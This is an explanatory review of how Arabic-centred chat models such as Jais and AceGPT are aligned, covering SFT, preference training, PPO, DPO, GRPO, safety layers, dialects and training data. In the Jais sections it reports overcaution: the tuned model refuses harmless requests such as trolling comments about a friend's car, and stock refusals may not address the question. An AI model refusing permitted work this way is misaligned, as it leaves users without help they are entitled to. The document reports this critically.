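# How Arabic Language Models Are Aligned: The Published Pipelines of Jais, AceGPT, ALLaM, Fanar and Others

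## How a chat model is aligned, and what a report can say about it

An Arabic-centred language model is a large language model whose builders chose its training text, and often its vocabulary, to serve Arabic as well as English. Since 2023, laboratories in the Gulf, China, Canada and elsewhere have released several as chat assistants. The best known are Jais, from Abu Dhabi; AceGPT, an adaptation of Meta's Llama 2; ALLaM, from the Saudi Data and AI Authority in Riyadh; and Fanar, from Qatar. Their potential users include over 400 million native Arabic speakers in 22 countries, according to *Mind the Gap* (Alkhowaiter, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2025), a review of Arabic training data.

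Most of these models came with a technical report, and the reports are the main public evidence on how the builders aligned them. "Alignment" has a fairly modest sense here. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and set the pattern for later chat models. It describes the goal as a model that acts as its user intends and is helpful, honest and harmless. In practice, alignment covers whatever builders do to a pretrained model to turn it into an assistant. Many authors call this post-training.

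### Supervised fine-tuning

Given some text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a pretrained model and a chat model respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and an executive order, much like a scraped web page. The chat model Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

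Developers of Arabic language models produce a pretrained model in one of two ways. Some train a model from scratch. Others take an existing model, usually one trained mostly on English, and train it further to predict the next word in new, largely Arabic text. This is called continued pretraining. Either way, the resulting model can continue a text but does not yet reliably answer users.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next; some reports call it instruction fine-tuning. The builders collect prompts, attach a written answer to each, and train the model further on the result. A chat template puts markers around every message to show whether it comes from the user, from the assistant or from the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The loss is the same as in pretraining, with one change: builders mask the prompt, meaning that they leave its tokens out of the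 sum. Training then improves the answers and spends nothing on predicting what users type. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before it.

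When training on conversations of several turns, builders can compute the loss on every assistant turn, or only on the last one, with the earlier turns as context. In the second case, they can still split a long conversation into one training sample per turn, as the ALLaM team did.

Researchers have not settled how much SFT data a model needs. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. Lambert estimates that around a million are useful today, with returns diminishing quickly after that, and notes that large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. The kind of data matters at least as much as the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also received preference training,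 so SFT data does not explain the whole gap, but the model trained only with SFT on the 13,000 prompts also did slightly better than both. Early Arabic SFT used similar collections, so a large example count in an Arabic report is weak evidence of a good assistant.

### Preference pairs and reward models

An SFT example contains an answer to imitate but none to avoid. Preference training provides both in a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt, the two answers and the label can each come from a different source, so a report that describes only one of them gives an incomplete account of the pipeline.

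The origins of InstructGPT's prompts, answers and rankings are all on record. The prompts, about 33,000, came from users of OpenAI's interface and from the raters. OpenAI's own models wrote the answers. The raters were about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Although the raters had written instructions and a shared chat room for questions, any two of them agreed on only 72.6 per cent of comparisons.

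Because human labels cost money, many builders now use AI feedback, in which a language model, called an LLM judge, marks the better answer. Lambert lists known biases of LLM judges toward long answers and toward answers in the judge's own style. These biases make it somewhat more likely that the preferred answers in a dataset come from an OpenAI model or one with a very similar style.

The source of the answers also matters. Answers are on-policy if they come from the model in training and off-policy if they come from another model. Tülu 3 found in 2024 that at least some of the answers should be on-policy. A year later, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than their source. Lambert reports both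 views and treats best practice as unsettled.

To turn pairs into a training signal, builders need an assumption about where preferences come from. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one to the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

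Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability is one half when the two scores are equal and 0.73 when the chosen answer scores one point higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 12 and 11.

A reward model is a language model that estimates these scores. Its builders add a small layer that outputs a single number, then train the whole model on preference pairs with the loss $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r))$, where $\phi$ are the reward model's parameters. The trained model approximates the preferences of the people (or the judge) who labelled the data, not those of people in general. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four fifths of their raters, the models predicted those raters' choices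 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6 per cent of the time. The drop is small, but all the raters were recruited through the same process, and over 96 per cent of the data was in English. They wrote that their procedure aligns a model to a specific group, mainly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

### PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning method that Ouyang and colleagues applied to the reward model. The aim is to maximise

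$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the model itself samples. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if an answer has a reward of 2.0 and its log-probability is 5 higher under the trained model than under the reference model, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the net reward is $2.0 - 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$.

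Without the penalty, optimisation tends to drift towards text that scores high but reads badly, because the reward model was trained only on answers resembling those of the SFT model and its scores are unreliable on other text. The penalty also keeps the answers varied.

Each round of PPO samples new answers, scores them, and compares each score with one predicted by another network, the value model. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if it scored above the prediction and less likely if it scored below, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model. PPO takes considerable computing resources because the builder must run the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model together.

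Raters preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But scores on some public benchmarks fell until the team mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage. Benchmark scores, which make up much of the evaluation in Arabic reports, can therefore fail to show the gains from preference training, or even fall when raters prefer the new answers.

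### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as PPO and used the fact that its best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the ideal model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with high-reward answers scaled up, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which comes to $\beta$ times the sum of two terms: the answer's log-probability under $\pi^*$ less its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the logarithm of $Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between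 two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, is a loss on the language model itself. Write $s_c$ for the chosen answer's log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $s_r$ for the same difference in the case of the rejected answer. The loss on one preference pair is then

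$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs in the dataset. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Take one pair and set $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are both zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 4 relative to the reference model and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 6. The margin is now $0.1 \times (4 - (-6)) = 1$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$. These shifts are gentler than they look, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens; in an answer of 200 tokens, a rise of 4 makes each token about 2 per cent likelier on average.

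A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point, as it does in PPO, because the loss approaches zero after smaller shifts. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shifts would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, and training would move the model very little further. Pairs that the model already orders correctly also get less weight in the gradient. The example pair's weight drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 once the margin reaches 1.

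However, the margin depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 12, the margin would again be 1 and the loss again 0.313, but the model would now be about seven times less likely to produce the answer that the raters liked. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both probabilities fall, as common in DPO runs. The lost probability must move to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data. How much harm this does in practice is not well understood.

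Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later controlled comparisons that Lambert reviews found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, probably because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers while PPO keeps sampling new ones. He adds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. This is probably why small teams favour DPO and related methods such as Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference training in one loss and needs no reference model.

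### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is reinforcement learning without the value model. The trained model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's own average serves as the forecast. Each answer gets an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the size of the group. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of the first and last answers becomes more likely, and every token of the middle two less likely. If all four rewards are equal, each one matches the mean and the group gives no signal, so prompts that are much too easy or much too hard are wasted. The KL penalty remains, but as a separate term in the loss and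 not as a deduction from the reward.

DeepSeek's researchers applied GRPO to about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Mathematics suits the method because answers can be checked for correctness. There is no comparable check for whether a reader in Amman would find a reply about mourning customs proper. For such prompts, GRPO still relies on a reward model or an LLM judge, which leaves open whose taste the scores reflect.

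### Safety stages

Builders can try to reduce harmful output at almost any stage. They can filter the training text, include refusals among the SFT answers, or add preference pairs in which the safe answer is the chosen one. They can write rules into the system prompt, or run a moderation filter, a separate model that checks prompts or answers while the system is in use. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on the second generation of Jais, discusses safety separately for data preparation, SFT and prompting. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a moderation filter for Arabic and English. To build the filter's cultural training data, the team generated about 134,000 English examples, translated them all into Arabic, and had a panel of LLM judges score how well the responses fitted Arab norms.

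Training on filtered data, refusals and preference pairs changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads only the weights gets the effects of this training but runs the model without the developer's system prompt or moderation filter.

Safety training also competes with helpfulness, so someone has to decide which takes priority. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They acknowledged the mismatch and left it for later work. Few readers would know to ask about such a rule if they had not reported it.

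### What Arabic adds

Arabic speakers use several varieties of Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written language of news, schools and official documents. People use a regional dialect at home and in most chats, and the dialects differ even in basic phrases. When asked how to say "How are you?" to a man, Jais 2 gave *kayfa ḥāluka* in MSA, *kīfak* for the Levant, *izzayak* for Egypt, *shlōnak* for the Gulf and *kīf dāyir* for Morocco. Many people also type Arabic in Latin letters, a practice known as Arabizi.

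Dialect variation complicates every stage above. SFT data written only in MSA does not show a model how to handle a prompt in Moroccan dialect, or whether to reply in that dialect. A preference label may depend on whether the rater thinks the model should reply in dialect, and a rater from Riyadh may be a poor judge of an answer in Algerian dialect. The number of raters is therefore of little use unless a report also gives their origins and dialects.

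The second difficulty is the supply of data. Alkhowaiter and colleagues searched the Hugging Face Hub, the main public repository for models and datasets, and sorted 366 Arabic post-training datasets by task. Translation, question answering and summarisation made up about 93 per cent of them. Less than 1 per cent covered cultural alignment, eight datasets covered robustness and safety, and none covered code generation. Another 341 datasets had too little documentation to categorise. The search could not reach private collections, some of which are held by national laboratories. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports proprietary Arabic sources alongside public ones. Teams without such collections still face a shortage.

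Builders fill the gap by machine-translating English SFT data or by having a stronger, English-centred model write the answers. *Hala Technical Report* (2025) describes roughly 4.5 million Arabic examples assembled through translation, and Bari and colleagues used translated data too. AceGPT's builders prompted GPT-4 in Arabic and found the replies more attuned to Arab culture than replies to English prompts. Both methods are cheap, but translated data keeps the concerns of the people who wrote the English prompts, and generated answers keep the style of the model that wrote them.

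A recent experiment suggests that aligning an Arabic model on translated general-purpose data makes its answers less culturally appropriate. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tuned the base model of Fanar-1 on an Arabic translation of UltraChat, a general dialogue set with no specifically Arab content. The resulting model scored 2.69 on a 1-to-5 scale of cultural appropriateness, 0.66 below the 3.35 of Fanar's own chat version. Poorer tuning in general might explain part of that loss, but two general-purpose models lost only 0.28 and 0.16 after the same swap. Much of Fanar's cultural fit therefore seems to come from its alignment data, and little from its Arabic pretraining. Because the swap replaced all of Fanar's post-training, the experiment cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of the preference stage.

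### Eight questions for every pipeline

To understand how a model came to behave as it does, a reader needs eight pieces of information from its builders. The table lists them beside OpenAI's answers for InstructGPT, which show how much a company can disclose without releasing the model's weights.

| Question | Answer in Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What was the starting model? | GPT-3, in three sizes from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters |
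| How large was the SFT set, and where did it come from? | About 13,000 prompts from users and raters; raters wrote the answers |
| Where did the preference prompts, answers and labels come from? | 33,000 prompts from users and raters; answers from OpenAI's own models; labels from human rankings |
| Who were the raters? | About 40 screened contractors; 72.6 per cent agreement |
| Which algorithm, with which settings? | PPO with a KL penalty on every token; a reward model of 6 billion parameters |
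| Which safety stages? | Removal of personal data from prompts; instructions to raters on harmful output |
| Which ablations? | SFT alone against PPO, and PPO with and without pretraining updates |
| What did the builders release? | Samples of the models' output on public benchmarks |

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one step to measure its effect. It takes the most resources of any item on the list, and it is the only one that shows how a stage affected the results. Without one, a builder who reports a better model after DPO on new data has shown that the combination worked, but not whether the algorithm, the data or the extra training caused the improvement.

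Builders often describe the same model in a paper, a model card (the summary page that accompanies a download) and a launch post, and these accounts may differ. They may cover different versions of the model, or one may be wrong. Omissions are harder to interpret, since a team that mentions no preference stage may have skipped it or run it without publishing the details.

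## Jais and Jais-chat, aligned by instruction tuning

Inception, an AI company in Abu Dhabi's G42 group, built the first Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in the same city, and Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips. They announced it at the end of August 2023 in an MBZUAI post, *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the pretrained model, Jais, which has 13 billion parameters, and the assistant they made from it, Jais-chat. Larger versions followed. In December 2025 MBZUAI and its partners replaced all of these models with Jais 2, reusing some of the old SFT data in rewritten form.

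The team trained Jais from scratch on 395 billion tokens, including 116 billion Arabic tokens, counting repeats. The Arabic data contained 72 billion distinct tokens, a quarter of which were machine-translated from English Wikipedia articles and books.

### The SFT data

For SFT, Sahu and colleagues assembled 3,683,144 Arabic and 6,016,756 English prompt-answer pairs, about 9.7 million in all. Inception's model card, *Jais-13b-chat*, lists 4 million and 6 million in one place and 3.8 million and 5.9 million in another, a discrepancy too small to matter. The Arabic pairs break down as follows.

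| Arabic source | Pairs | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| xP3 | 1,375,257 | 37.3% | Language tasks in Arabic, from a multilingual collection |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,251,444 | 34.0% | Academic language tasks, machine-translated |
| Baize | 590,846 | 16.0% | Dialogues, machine-translated |
| Unnatural Instructions, Alpaca | 250,380 | 6.8% | Written by a language model in English, then machine-translated |
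| Natural Questions, Dolly, HC3, Basic-Conv | 108,733 | 3.0% | Questions and short chats, machine-translated |
| Bactrian | 66,880 | 1.8% | Accounts conflict |
| SafetyQA | 22,617 | 0.6% | Refusals, partly translated |
| NativeQA | 15,018 | 0.4% | The team's own questions and answers on the UAE and its region |
| NER | 1,969 | 0.1% | An Arabic name-recognition dataset, reformatted |

Machine translation produced about 60 per cent of these pairs. The exact share is unclear because Sahu and colleagues list Bactrian among the sets they translated but mark it as untranslated in their table of counts. Of the untranslated pairs, 94 per cent come from xP3, which turns existing language-processing datasets into prompts rather than collecting native conversation. NativeQA, the only general set the team wrote about its own region, supplies one in 245 of the Arabic pairs.

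The English data is similar. Two collections of academic tasks, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, supply two thirds of it, and their answers average about ten words. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to models trained on closely related collections. About 460,000 more English pairs come from datasets in which a language model, usually ChatGPT, wrote the examples.

The team translated with its own system, a standard transformer trained on public parallel text. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human reference translations, the system scored 31 on a public test set and 40 on held-out data. Those scores describe the system in general, and Sahu and colleagues report only one check on the SFT data itself. They reviewed each task in Super-NaturalInstructions and removed those that translation would break, such as counting words ("and his house" is a single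 word in Arabic). They do not report that anyone read a sample of the translated pairs or estimated how many were wrong. They also don't describe the people who did the checking, though the acknowledgements name two people who helped with Arabic annotation and evaluation.

Dialects play no visible part. Inception gives the model's languages as MSA and English, and warns users not to assume equal skill in dialects.

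The SFT run lasted from 11 to 13 August 2023. The team masked the prompts and padded each example to fill its own sequence. According to Inception, the learning rate rose to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 400 steps and then fell to a tenth of that. The run took 8,705 steps of 3,392 sequences each, for a total of 29.5 million sequences, or about three passes through the data.

### Safety in layers

Sahu and colleagues included refusals in the SFT data, then built further safeguards around the hosted chat service. They present these safeguards partly as examples for other developers.

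Data preparation contributed little to alignment. To reduce noise, the team removed Arabic documents that were very short or very long, had too few Arabic characters, or contained words of more than 100 characters, and stripped out web code and boilerplate. The paper does not describe a filter for hateful or dangerous text. The team also filtered Arabic text less aggressively than English because it was scarce.

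The safety examples in SFT do most of the work inside the model. SafetyQA has 21,936 English and 22,617 Arabic pairs, about 0.5 per cent of the whole SFT set. Its prompts come from DoNotAnswer, a collection of about 6,000 questions meant to provoke harmful output, and from OLID, a dataset of offensive language. The team also gathered about 1,000 Arabic items on religion and politics from websites. With these examples it tried to teach five rules:

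- avoid discriminatory or toxic language, even when the user asks for it;
- do not leak private information;
- take care where a wrong answer could do material harm, as in medicine or law;
- refuse to help with unethical or illegal acts;
- make clear that the user is talking to a chatbot, especially if the user seems to rely on it too much.

Some examples also steer the model away from "certain aspects of religion and politics". Sahu and colleagues don't say which aspects or who chose them, which is a significant omission for a model with users in many Arab countries.

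Every answer in SafetyQA is a polite refusal. That suits a question about money laundering, but the rule on medicine and law calls for careful answers. The published evidence that the tuning worked is five before-and-after examples, all in English. Asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the earlier model suggested buying a gun and spending the last dollar on ice cream, while the tuned model refused. The tuned model also refused to write five trolling comments about a friend's new car, which some users would find overcautious. Sahu and colleagues give no refusal rates for harmful or harmless prompts, so the examples show that the behaviour changed, but not how reliably or whether it also changed in Arabic.

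The third measure is the system prompt, which has English and Arabic versions. It forbids harmful, sexist, racist and illegal content, and medical, legal, financial or professional advice. It also tells the model to watch for users who try to trick it, and to "stay positive and do not say bad things about anything". The hosted version ends with an instruction not to write verses from the Quran, presumably because a misquoted verse would cause offence. Inception left this line out of the prompt for the downloadable model. A model may not follow its system prompt. In a sample answer in the paper's appendix, Jais-chat advised a user with $10,000 to consider spreading the money across stocks, bonds and cash, which is financial advice that the prompt should have prevented if it was in use.

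The fourth layer consists of classifiers outside the model. The team fine-tuned two from JABER, an Arabic language model, one for offensive language and one for hate speech, using 7,000 labelled examples for training and 1,000 for validation. The offensive-language classifier reached 94.8 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of 91.0, and the hate-speech classifier reached 96.6 per cent and 81.0. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It is the better guide when true cases are rare, because a classifier can then score high accuracy by hardly ever flagging anything. The hate-speech classifier is clearly weaker by F1. If either classifier flags a message, the user gets a refusal and Jais-chat never receives the text.

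Finally, keyword filters scan the user's message for obscene or explicit terms, using a public list of offensive words and the team's own additions. A match again triggers a fixed refusal. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that such lists produce false alarms and go out of date, but do not measure how often.

| Measure | What it catches | Someone who downloads Jais-chat | The hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
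| Data preparation | Noisy or badly formed text | Affected, but with little safety benefit | The same |
| Safety examples in SFT | Harmful requests, some religious and political topics | Protected | Protected |
| System prompt | A long list of content types, attempts at trickery | Protected only after adding the prompt | Protected |
| Classifiers | Offensive or hateful wording in the user's message | Not protected | Protected |
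| Keyword lists | Obscene terms in the user's message | Not protected | Protected |

Both kinds of filter check the user's words, so a politely phrased request for help with money laundering, which contains no insults or obscenity, would probably pass them. The team describes no filter on the model's answers, so even the hosted service depends on the SFT refusals and the system prompt for such requests. The team also released the base model, which lacks the SFT refusals.

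### No preference training

Sahu and colleagues report no reward model and no training on preference pairs. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback only in their review of related work, where they credit it with improving factuality and reducing toxicity, and they don't explain why they left it out. The shortage of Arabic preference data and the cost of running PPO are plausible reasons, but this is a guess. *Jais 2*, in its short account of the first Jais models, likewise mentions only bilingual pretraining and SFT.

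The team used one preference dataset, HH-RLHF, a public English collection that pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one for each prompt. They kept 214,342 examples with the accepted answers as ordinary SFT data and discarded the rejected answers. Jais-chat therefore learned from human preferences only by imitating the accepted answers. HH-RLHF is not among the datasets the team translated, so these examples were only in English.

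### Testing the chat model

To test open-ended Arabic answers, the team had 80 questions from an existing English set, Vicuna-Instructions-80, translated into Arabic by hand. The questions cover eight categories, including writing, general knowledge, role-play, and mathematics and coding. GPT-4 was given two models' answers in random order and scored each from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The main comparison included six models, so each received 400 scores (80 questions against five opponents) and could reach at most 4,000 points.

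ChatGPT and Claude each beat the 13-billion-parameter Jais-chat by roughly 400 points, or about one point per answer. The gap was much smaller on common-sense, knowledge, writing and generic questions, where Jais-chat finished 35 points behind Claude and 114 behind ChatGPT out of a possible 2,000. Jais-chat did much worse in mathematics and coding.

This was a respectable result for a model of its size in 2023, but the scores reflect GPT-4's preferences in Arabic text, and the judging prompt did not include safety or cultural fit as criteria. Sahu and colleagues call human evaluation "crucial" but relied on GPT-4 because human rating is expensive and inconsistent. They also cited studies in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers.

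The team also compared the base and chat models on multiple-choice tests, which isolates the effect of SFT. The average rose from 46.5 to 48.4 per cent in Arabic, where random guessing scores 33.6, and from 53.9 to 57.3 in English. These gains are weak evidence of better conversation. The multilingual model BLOOMz had the best Arabic average of any rival, 42.9, but in the chat test its answers averaged less than 1 point out of 10 against Jais-chat.

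### Jais-30B

The next model had 30 billion parameters. G42's launch post, *Jais-30B*, describes extending the earlier SFT data with conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and with Arabic conversations from other open GPT datasets. The additions were meant to improve long conversations and summaries, which the academic task collections had not done. The new answers brought in OpenAI's style and probably some effects of its preference training. Inception's model card, *Jais-30b-chat-v1*, omits all of this. It mentions an in-house Arabic dataset and translated English instructions but gives no pair counts.

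The post and the card also differ on the training method. G42 describes packing several examples into each sequence, which made training eight times faster. The team did not stop the model from attending to unrelated examples earlier in a sequence, and was surprised that test results improved anyway. According to Inception, the team padded each example and did not pack. The settings on the card fit G42's account better. The run took 7,086 steps with 528 sequences per batch, or 3.7 million sequences in total. Without packing, it would have covered less than 40 per cent of the 9.7 million pairs in the old SFT set, and even less of the extended one. The card's sentence on padding is identical to the one on the 13-billion-parameter card, so the builders may have copied it.

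G42 reports 21,709 English and 22,474 Arabic safety examples, slightly fewer than SafetyQA had in the first paper. The rules are also nearly the same, so this is probably the old set with light editing. A new detail is that where a source dataset had no safe response, the builders drew one from a stock of ready-made refusals. A model trained this way may learn to refuse in general terms without addressing the question.

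In a general passage on AI safety, G42 also writes that AI systems "are trained based on human preferences and feedback loops", but the post does not describe preference pairs, raters or a preference-training algorithm for Jais-30B. G42 mentions regular bias audits without giving methods or results, and states that anyone using Jais models must add safety guardrails. The model card keeps the long safety prompt but omits the earlier card's sentence about safety fine-tuning.

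GPT-4 rated the new chat model's Arabic answers above the old one's about 85 per cent of the time, on the same 80 questions. The new model's Arabic answers were also 160 per cent longer by G42's measure of verbosity. LLM judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, and the 2023 judging prompt had explicitly rewarded detail, so some of that win rate may reflect length rather than quality.

A separate test of about 320 multiple-choice questions on the UAE shows more clearly how SFT affected local knowledge. In Arabic, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 62.3 per cent after SFT. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.1 to 51.9 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

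### The 2024 family

In 2024 Jais's developers released 20 models with 590 million to 70 billion parameters. Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* covers the models trained from scratch and the "adapted" ones, which started from Meta's Llama 2. For the adapted models, Inception added 32,000 Arabic tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and continued pretraining on Arabic, English and code, using 334 billion Arabic tokens for the largest model.

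All the chat models use the same kind of SFT data, with about 10 million English and 4 million Arabic pairs. Nearly all the growth since 2023 was in English, and the Arabic share fell from 38 to about 29 per cent. The developers list the sources as filtered open datasets, in-house human data for "cultural adaptation", machine translation, distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) and self-chat, in which a model generates both sides of a conversation. They don't give a count for any of them. The 2023 paper has enough detail to show how little of the Arabic data concerned the region, but the later documentation does not.

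Inception discloses even less about safety, listing no safety examples, classifiers or keyword filters for the 2024 models. It has also cut the system prompt's long list of prohibitions to a request to be helpful, respectful and honest and to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe". The developers may have kept the refusals in the SFT data and judged the long prompt unnecessary, or they may have relaxed their approach. The model card doesn't include enough detail to tell which, and Inception doesn't mention preference training there either.

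SFT affected the models unevenly. On the Arabic tests, the average score of the 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch rose from 46.1 to 50.3 per cent, while that of the smallest model fell from 39.7 to 37.8. The largest changes were on ArabicMMLU, a set of questions written in Arabic on regional knowledge, where one 30-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 59.9. SFT on short academic answers may have taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions more than it taught new facts. To test conversation, the developers again had GPT-4 compare answers to the 80 Vicuna questions, and they report large improvements over the earlier Jais models in both languages. They report no ratings by Arabic speakers and no safety test.

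## AceGPT, trained with a reward model and PPO

Two weeks after the first Jais, AceGPT was released by researchers at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD) and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, in China, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) describes a pipeline that starts from Meta's Llama 2 and adds the two stages that Jais lacked, reward model training and PPO. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for the Arabic data.

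The team wanted to fix what it called the "localization issue", the tendency of models tuned on translated English data to answer Arabic questions with Western examples. It asked several models 20 open questions in Arabic and counted the people named in the answers. Only 3 of the 25 names from Jais-13B were Arabic, compared with 12 of 45 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22 of 56 from GPT-4 and 31 of 62 from AceGPT. Asked about holy books, Jais described only the Bible. Counting names is a crude test because no one knows what share of them should be Arabic, but Jais's answers do look odd for a model built for Arabic speakers.

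### Continued pretraining and SFT

The AceGPT team had 24 GPUs for pretraining, which limited how much Arabic text it could use. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 30 billion tokens, 19.2 billion of them Arabic, and the 13-billion-parameter version on 10 billion, 6 billion of them Arabic. By comparison, Jais was trained on 116 billion Arabic tokens. To save money, the team also kept Llama 2's vocabulary, which contains the Arabic letters but encodes Arabic text inefficiently.

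For SFT, the researchers had GPT-4 write new answers in Arabic instead of translating English ones, because GPT-4's answers depend on the language of the question. In their example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is forbidden for a woman to confess her love to a man. In English, it answered that social norms have evolved and the practice is increasingly accepted. In Arabic, it answered that Islam does not necessarily forbid it, but that she should do it decently, perhaps through her family. Some of this difference may come from the wording, since the Arabic question uses *haram*, a term of Islamic law, where the English uses the neutral "forbidden".

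| Dataset | Source of the questions | Source of the answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora-Arabic | Arabic questions from the website Quora | GPT-4 | 43,050 |
| Alpaca-Arabic | English set, translated by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49,969 |
| Evol-Instruct-Arabic | English set, translated by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 69,997 |
| Code-Alpaca-Arabic | English set, translated by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 20,022 |
| Alpaca | English set, written by a language model | GPT-4 | 49,969 |
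| Alpaca-Chinese | English set, translated by GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 49,969 |
| ShareGPT | People chatting with ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 80,179 |

The Quora questions are the most distinctive part. Their most frequent names include Mohammed, Ali, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, while Alpaca's include John Smith and the United States. The Quora questions make up less than a quarter of the Arabic examples, and the other Arabic prompts are translated from English. The team therefore localised only a minority of its questions, although it localised most of its answers.

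The seven sets hold 363,155 examples. To raise the share of Arabic, the team repeated Arabic sets three times, and it reports a final mixture of 629,293 examples. The recipe in the paper does not produce that total. The total matches exactly if all four Arabic sets count three times, ShareGPT counts once and the English and Chinese Alpaca sets are left out, but Huang and colleagues write that they included the Chinese set. It also matches if Alpaca-Arabic counts only once, but that also contradicts the paper. On either reading, at least 71 per cent of the mixture was Arabic, compared with 38 per cent for Jais.

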